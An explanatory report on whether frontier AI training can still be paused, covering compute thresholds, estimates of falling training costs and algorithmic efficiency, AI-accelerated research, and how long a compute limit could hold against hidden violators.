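# Can frontier AI development still be paused or shut down? Falling training costs, the spread of models, and political will

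## What a pause would stop, and the argument that it is too late

A pause in frontier AI development would temporarily stop the training of AI models more capable than existing ones, which would stay in use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Public calls for a pause go back to 2023. Many people reply that it is too late, because training gets cheaper every year, anyone can download capable models, and no competitor will stop first. Some of them also think that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the disagreement is often more about whether a pause is possible than whether it is desirable.

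### How developers make and run a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for any input. Training finds those numbers. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing, the developer runs the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples, and with rewards for good answers, to make it a usable product. Inference means running the finished model, which computes a reply to a user's request one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

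Both activities consume computing power, or "compute". Engineers measure the amount of work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the capacity to do it in chips. Since chips differ in speed, the research institute Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it divides the number of 8-bit operations that a chip can in theory perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip, 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives an estimate of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

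Training a frontier model requires many chips working at once. A single H100 running at its rated speed would take about 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would take six days at that speed, though in practice the run would take some weeks because chips rarely reach their rated speed. The chips must also exchange intermediate results throughout the run, at terabytes per second according to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), so developers place them close together and link them with very fast connections.

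Inference for a single reply takes much less computation than training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of training text, and inference takes two per parameter for every token of the reply. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly four trillion times the 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP it needs to produce one token. One device can run a compressed model of that size, though the largest models need more than one. A company with hundreds of millions of users still needs a huge number of chips for inference, but each conversation is a separate job, so the chips handling it don't need to be connected to those handling other conversations.

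A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access can change the safety filters, cut off a customer or switch the model off. It gives up those powers if it publishes the weights, which makes the model open-weight. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that users can copy, modify and redistribute downloaded weights without the original developer seeing or influencing what they do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only several months.

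### Pacing, pausing and shutting down

Pacing slows progress at the frontier without stopping it. The best-known proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and could not move on until outside evaluators had confirmed that they had done so.

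A pause forbids the next, stronger model. Nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, so most proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run is forbidden or needs supervision. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Nora Belrose, a researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, predicted that labs operating legally would exploit the definition of what is forbidden by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

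A shutdown would also end the use of existing models. David Manheim was surprised to find support for this in the same 2023 debate, which the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Pause For Thought* summarises. A sizeable group wanted to return to the state of AI before GPT-4. Manheim, who favours regulation with the power to halt dangerous work, also concluded that many opponents of a pause were attacking something its supporters had not proposed. The terms are easy to misunderstand. In that debate, a "total stop" meant a ban on new training with no planned end, and a person could favour it while still using the models already on sale.

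### Feasible for whom, and for how long

A restriction on AI development is technically feasible if someone could prevent violations or find them within the breakout time, the period that a party breaking the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. It is politically feasible if those with power over AI development would agree to it and keep to it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. It divides enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity, meaning chips outside any monitoring scheme.

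Technical and political feasibility affect each other. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that reliable checks on what a chip is doing let permitted work continue, which makes governments more willing to sign an agreement. Conversely, a government that refuses to admit inspectors removes one of the technical means of verifying compliance.

Neither kind means much without a duration and a list of participants. One company can stop briefly on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A country with a lead can pause for almost as long as that lead and still be ahead. In an example from the 2023 debate, if the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for almost two years. A stop lasting decades would be much harder, because every state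 able to make advanced chips would have to join or be coerced, and the rules would have to cover ever smaller computers as training methods improved.

### The open letter of March 2023

The first large public attempt to secure a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

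More than 30,000 people signed the letter within six months, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit his company to the request. No general pause followed. The laboratories went on to newer models, and in September Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) cited the investment as one of several developments that made the supposed pause look more like a starting gun. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the companies were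 "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur".

The letter's failure to bring about a pause is evidence against relying on voluntary appeals, but it shows little about whether a law with inspectors would work. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make the subject respectable. The letter had no means of enforcement, and no government took up its call for a moratorium. Even among people who feared AI, the six-month pause had few defenders, and the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to argue for it. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Critics also feared an overhang, in which unused chips build up during a pause and allow a sudden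 jump when it ends.

Amodei objects to the early proposals for a different reason: he thinks they "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By July 2026, opinion inside the laboratories had shifted enough that more than 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

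### The cat and the bag

The argument that it is too late for any of this has four premises, which its proponents seldom separate:

1. The compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.
2. Nobody can recall the models and know-how already released.
3. Those who would break a pause therefore become too many and too small to find.
4. Rivals will not restrain themselves.

Therefore no pause can hold.

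In January 2026, eight months before he called for pacing, Amodei gave the fullest recent version of the too-late argument by the head of a laboratory. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful systems is "incredibly simple" and that if one company does not build them, "others will do so nearly as fast". If all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no means of enforcement that might persuade them to stop. When he later called for pacing, he withdrew the claim about slowing but not the one about stopping. Even in January he made an exception, because he believed that democracies could delay autocracies by a few years if they denied them chips and chipmaking equipment. That plan works only if governments can control hardware well enough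 to hold back a determined state.

The claim about falling compute combines two trends. Hardware is becoming cheaper and faster, and better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability each year by a factor called the efficiency gain. Astral Codex Ten's post extends both trends to a day, perhaps decades off, when people could train cutting-edge models on laptops. Belrose expected enforcement to become "harder and harder" for the same reason. Tegmark, on the opposite side, shares the worry and compared small, efficient models to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. The two camps disagree about how much time remains. The cost of a fixed capability can also fall while the cost of frontier models rises, because developers spend their savings on larger models.

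Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote the 2026 essay *China has all but caught up* just after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He judged this open-weight model largely on a par with the best American ones, although users need large-scale hardware to run it. He wrote of a proposal to outlaw such models that "the cat is already out of the bag". *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece from the same summer, uses a similar argument against a pause: "The pausers, moreover, are already too late." Its evidence is that Chinese hackers had already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. Because that model was already in circulation, the attack has no direct bearing on whether anyone could stop the training of a stronger one. Marcus himself had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

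The claim that violators become too many and too small to find is an inference, and it depends on how small a dangerous training run can be. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that enforcement gets harder as the compute required for a violation shrinks. They look for each measure's breaking point, the facility size or compute level below which it stops working, and they expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the monitoring of known facilities or the tracking of new chips. On this view, violators can be found while dangerous training runs are large but not once the runs shrink below some size, so anyone who says that it is too late has to show that training has already shrunk that far. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot use export controls to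 stop frontier AI from spreading, but one country imposes those controls without an agreement with the countries they target.

The premise about rivals is political. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each laboratory may do better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* extends the reasoning to states and calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy". It argues that a state that pauses while a rival secretly continues risks permanent subordination, whereas a state caught cheating faces only a finite penalty. This argument depends heavily on secrecy, as Amodei's does on the lack of a means of enforcement. If inspectors could reliably find a large training run, a government would have less need to trust its rivals. Tegmark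 also objects that talk of inevitability is "disturbing defeatism" that helps to produce the predicted outcome.

The argument that it is too late conflates preventing stronger models with recalling existing ones. A published model can't be recalled, because no authority can reach every copy, but the next model still requires a training run and the chips to carry it out. *We need a hardware moratorium now* also says of released weights that "once out, they cannot be recalled", but concludes that governments should act on hardware because it is the physical choke point.

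Models and methods that have already spread directly obstruct a shutdown, whereas they weaken a pause to the extent that they reduce the compute a violator would need for further training. A developer can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut known as distillation, and can reuse published methods from earlier training runs.

The four premises need to be tested separately because they rest on different kinds of evidence, and one could be true while another is false. The cost of training comes first because how fast it falls determines when, if ever, violators become too small to find.

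## How fast the cost of training falls

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability is falling fast and the price of a unit of compute is falling slowly, but the cost of the largest training run at any given time is rising. People who say that training gets cheaper every year may mean any of the three.

OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, cost about $43,000 to $50,000 to train. In 2024 the engineer Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) attributes the saving to three factors. Computing had become about ten times cheaper. Karpathy also needed only about a third as many operations, because he had better training text and did not train on the same text repeatedly. Fuller use of the chips cut the cost by another factor of about 2.25. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four,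 so the split is rough, but the overall fall is not in doubt.

The estimate of a tenfold drop in the price of computing is based on rental rates. Google's TPU v3 cost $8 an hour in 2019 and Nvidia's H100 cost $3.44 an hour in 2024, and the H100 is several times faster. Operations per dollar therefore rose about elevenfold in five years, or 1.6 times a year. Some of that gain comes from rating the H100 on 8-bit operations, which are less precise than those of older chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a slower rate for hardware, crediting Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip density, with a factor of 32 in ten years, or 1.4 times a year.

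The compute used in leading training runs has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models. If computing gets 1.4 to 1.6 times cheaper each year, spending on such runs must still grow two and a half to three times a year. Developers publish few figures for their 2026 models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, places current runs at roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the 2024 rental price and the H100's full rated speed, runs of that size would cost about $48 million to $480 million. At realistic speeds they would cost several times more, not counting failed runs, experiments and salaries.

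Training compute does not grow with every new model. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's index *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a product, and applied them to a smaller model. The analysts expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

While the race continues, each new model needs a larger and more conspicuous facility than the last. But if governments paused development by forbidding a particular level of capability, the compute needed to reach that level would fall over time.

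### Effective compute

Most of that fall would come from software, meaning better methods and better data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains the efficiency gain with a graph of capability against training compute. Each generation of methods has its own rising curve, and an improvement moves the curve to the left because a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. If the old methods needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for some capability and the new ones need 10²⁴, the gain is a factor of 3. Researchers multiply a developer's actual compute by this factor to get its effective compute. A laboratory that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency therefore has six times as much effective compute, but a compute threshold restrains only the increase in actual compute.

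One way to estimate the gain is to choose a capability level, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and plot those models' compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to these points gives the annual gain. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this method at several capability levels to models released between 2023 and 2025. It uses compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from a composite index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The median gain across the capability levels was a factor of 16 a year, which halves the required compute every 2.9 months, while a weighted mean gave a factor of almost 60 a year.

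The gap between 16 and 60 shows how much a few steep lines can affect the estimate. Each line is based on a handful of models, and one capability level gave a factor of 30,000 a year. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. The two companies probably differed in efficiency to begin with, since treating the whole difference as a month of progress would imply a factor of more than 200 million a year. Scher's own overall judgement was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

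The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates capability, compute and date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 AI models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k they compared models of different sizes within one family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

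That figure is only as reliable as the value of k, which is based on twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4, LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues had no good explanation for the difference between the model families.

For some time the usual estimate was a factor of 3 a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a statistical study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023, and a later recalculation put its 95% interval at 1.5 to 64. Ho, who led that study, now guesses a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He also concedes a serious objection to the study, which is that it treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill calculated that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster.

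### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement concerns distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute and ignore the compute used to train its teacher, which makes this look like a gain of thirty or forty times. Scher's fastest rates include models that may have been distilled. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such models, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation.

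For assessing a pause, an estimate that excludes distillation is more accurate. A violator could use distillation to reproduce a larger existing model's capabilities with less compute but, as Ho notes, distillation doesn't give access to higher capabilities. A factor of 16 or 60 a year therefore describes how quickly existing capabilities spread. It probably overstates how quickly the compute needed for the next, forbidden model would fall, unless a laboratory already had such a model in secret.

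Better data explains another part. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, it would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but the designs of the two models do not look different enough to account for that. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers mainly improved their training data. They moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers cared about. He thinks new designs and training algorithms have contributed more since 2024.

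Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models with different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly depended on each other. The combined gain was only 1.57 times a year, about half the usual estimate, and Patel and Han warn that runs this small would miss any improvement that works mainly at large scale. Their test also used fairly easy questions, and different data might help more on harder ones.

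Most estimates largely leave out post-training, so they may understate how fast the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Part of that gain shifts cost from training to use, because a reasoning model uses more compute each time it answers. Developers disclose so little about post-training compute that nobody outside has measured a reliable trend.

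A developer can train a model to do well on well-known benchmarks without improving it as much elsewhere, so progress measured on those benchmarks looks somewhat faster than it is. Ho thinks the effect is modest, because models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. As a simple check that avoids most of the statistics, he compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies that training became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year.

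Estimates that agree can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of a factor of about 3 or 4 a year, one of them a guess by Amodei, and argues that they describe different things. One of the three is for the cost of running models, where most of the saving comes from distillation.

### Gains that appear only at scale

All the estimates so far assume the efficiency gain is the same for every developer. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally, and their result matters more for a pause than whether the gain is 3 or 10.

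The researchers started with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much compute the altered version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most single improvements reduced the required compute by less than half. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. After adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and designs that activate only part of the model for each token, they could explain a factor of about 76. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had estimated a total factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

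To look for the missing factor of almost 300, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind current language models, at increasing sizes. The largest had 29 million parameters, tiny by present standards. The Transformers' advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

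Suppose an LSTM's avoidable error shrinks in proportion to C⁻ᵃ as compute C grows, and a Transformer's shrinks in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. The efficiency gain is the compute the LSTM needs to reach a given error, divided by the compute the Transformer needs to reach the same error. It is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − a/b, where C is the LSTM's compute. Because b is larger than a, the gain rises with every increase in compute, even if nobody invents anything further. Most estimates assume a constant gain, which is correct only if a equals b.

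Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models of 2023, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers is a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, whose benefit also depends on scale, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. Ho discusses the figures from an earlier version of the paper, which were more than 20,000 in total and 2.23 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. In both versions, two innovations account for most of the progress.

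Recent Transformers of one particular type would show an efficiency gain that grows by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but a constant twofold gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Much of the apparent progress from new inventions may have come from developers buying more compute, which increased the benefit of the Transformer, invented in 2017.

The weak point is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 depends on the straight line continuing for another five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two innovations kept their majority share when they raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter. They did no experiments on data, left out post-training and stopped at 2023.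 The direction of the result seems sound to readers who are cautious about methods, such as Ho, but he thinks improved data explains the most recent progress better, because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

### What a small evader would gain

According to these results, frontier developers got efficiency gains in the thousands over a decade, while someone training at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have got a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 from hardware. Between those two scales, the gain shrinks about 2.3 times for each tenfold cut in compute. If the next major invention followed the same pattern as the last one, an evader with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would get roughly a fifth of the benefit. That would be a real handicap, but it would not make evasion pointless. The small runs in these experiments are also billions of times smaller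 than a frontier run, whereas a serious violator would try to operate much closer to the threshold.

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than its designers assumed. One proposed treaty combines a cap with a ban on research into more efficient methods, partly because its drafters expected required compute to fall threefold every year. Forethought calculates, from the earlier version of the experiments, that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of that slower progress came from the Transformer. If future improvements follow the same pattern, the case for banning efficiency research is weaker. However, Forethought warns that the past may be a poor guide to what researchers would find at scales nobody has explored.

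Improvements in training data may favour violators. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have much less room for useless text than large ones. If so, a violator with few chips would lose much of the benefit of new designs but keep the benefit of good data. That benefit is limited, because nearly all the text collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and choosing better pages can only improve a model so far.

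The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows how much people can improve training efficiency without large experiments. Contestants use eight H100s and the same data to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Gundlach compared the records with the original GPT-2 and found that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or around 2.2 with better data included. None of the winning techniques clearly gives larger gains at larger scale, and some work only on small models.

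| Source | Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Statistical model, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, distilled models excluded | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Lines at fixed capability levels, 2023–2025 | Median 16, weighted mean almost 60 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Judgement, all stages of training | 10 (2 to 50) |
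| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, recipes and data | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |
| Gundlach | Speedrun records, data held constant | 1.6 |

The experiments give lower figures than the studies of released models, and scale is only part of the reason. None of the experiments covers post-training, and Gundlach's speedrun figure also leaves out data. It is reasonable to expect that the compute needed for a forbidden capability would keep falling during a pause, though probably somewhat more slowly than the studies of released models suggest.

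### AI that speeds up the research

These estimates describe research done mostly by people. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the first detailed outside account of what happens when AI does more of the research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

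METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the company's rate of progress on a composite benchmark was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI assistance. Employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though such self-assessments are hard to interpret.

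Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. If software alone doubled the pace of progress, the annual efficiency gain would have to be at least squared, from a factor of 3 to 9 or more. This indicates how large the effect could be but is not a new estimate, because METR measured one company's benchmark scores rather than the compute needed for a fixed capability.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Progress had also sped up before AI did much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a faster trend in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. METR agrees that causes other than AI doing research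 played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted most of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, some of the knowledge behind the latest efficiency gains has not yet spread, and someone evading a pause could not look it up.

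It is harder to say whether the gains would continue if large experiments stopped. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute was likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that assessment. It was also studying a company with plenty of compute, so the finding doesn't show what would happen under a compute cap.

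*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour (including AI) to the power 0.55, multiplied by the compute available for experiments to the power 0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's figure of about 80% to less than half.

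By the same formula, cutting experimental compute to a tenth would slow software progress to about 35% of its former pace. Research labour would have to grow six- to sevenfold to compensate. AI could conceivably supply that much, since existing models would stay in use. But the exponents are assumptions, and the formula treats all experiments as interchangeable. If important improvements show their value only in large runs, extra labour on small runs would make up less of the loss. Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale matters for discovering methods as well as using them, since a method that looks unremarkable at small scale may never attract attention if nobody can test it at a larger one.

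A limit on the final training run would therefore also slow efficiency gains somewhat, because it would rule out the largest experiments. To slow them further, governments would have to restrict the total compute that laboratories spend on research, an approach that Tadepalli's result supports. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a limit on single large runs, because a laboratory can divide its research among many small jobs, and the speedrun shows that some of that research needs only eight chips.

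## How long a limit on training could hold

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. How long it holds depends on how fast efficiency improves, how much compute a violator could use unnoticed, and how much compute a dangerous model would need with present methods. Nobody knows the last of these, so any estimate is partly a guess.

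### Where to set the threshold

Most plans have two thresholds, a higher one for banning training runs and a lower one for supervising them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer to regulate compute rather than capability, partly because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit of 10²⁵ for Al Ramiah and colleagues, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give that figure as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten also list 10²⁷ for *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future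 Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in training, roughly 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so 100 H100s complete about 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and 10,000 complete about 10²⁶.

| Plan | Ban above (FLOP) | Supervision above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year |
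|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 80,000 |

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra "probably" took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. This is an outsider's estimate. If the chips were as fast as H100s, the run would have used about 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the total would be higher with newer chips. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP might therefore have allowed the Astra run, while a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is several hundred times lower than the estimated total.

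Miotti would also limit a facility's speed to 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰. Miotti's limit is about the speed of 10,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit performance. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years at that speed, so the speed limit is the main constraint on a large run in Miotti's plan. The same run would take about four months at Aguirre's limit.

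Scher and colleagues set their ban below the compute used for existing models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody can tell in advance at what scale a model becomes dangerous and they want a margin for better methods. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight and cannot be recalled, but inspectors could still prevent large modifications, so the draft agreement limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. It also allows clusters of up to 16 H100s to operate without monitoring. They calculate that a cluster of 16 would need two years to reach the ban's threshold, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic. At the speed used in the table, it would need five years.

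Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms keep improving the models below a fixed threshold, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest letting an expert panel revise the threshold quickly, using a broad set of capability tests. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier one. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

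Each reduction makes enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten add that faster chips and training methods that tolerate slow connections make it easier to assemble any given amount of compute in secret.

### When an evader catches up

Suppose the leading training run used R times as much compute as an evader can muster, and the efficiency gain is a factor of g a year. After t years, matching the leading model takes only 1/gᵗ of the original compute. The evader catches up when gᵗ equals R, which gives

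t = ln R / ln g

If the leading run used 10²⁶ FLOP and the evader runs 100 H100s for a year, R is about 100. The table shows the result for evaders of several sizes, using efficiency gains that span the range of published estimates.

| Evader's H100s | R | Years at g = 1.6 | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
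| 10 | 1,000 | 14.7 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Because the time a limit can hold depends on the logarithm of R, tighter enforcement extends it slowly. At a threefold gain each year, inspectors who cut the largest hidden facility from 1,000 chips to 100 add about two years, and another tenfold cut adds about two more.

Using Fithian's estimate of the Astra run, R is roughly 330 to 500 for an evader running 100 H100s for a year. That evader would catch up in about five and a half years at a yearly gain of 3, or about two and a half years at a gain of 10. An evader with 10,000 H100s would need little more than a year at a gain of 3.

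A violator who only caught up with Astra would not defeat a pause, however, because Astra would still be in use and the concern is a stronger model. Suppose a dangerous model would take ten times as much compute as Astra with present methods, or about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest facility a violator could hide holds 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think facilities that nobody is deliberately concealing remain mostly detectable down to roughly that size. R is then about 40, and the limit holds for almost 8 years at a gain of 1.6, 3.4 years at a gain of 3 and 1.6 years at a gain of 10. If inspectors could find everything above 1,000 chips, each period would be longer by the time efficiency takes to improve tenfold.

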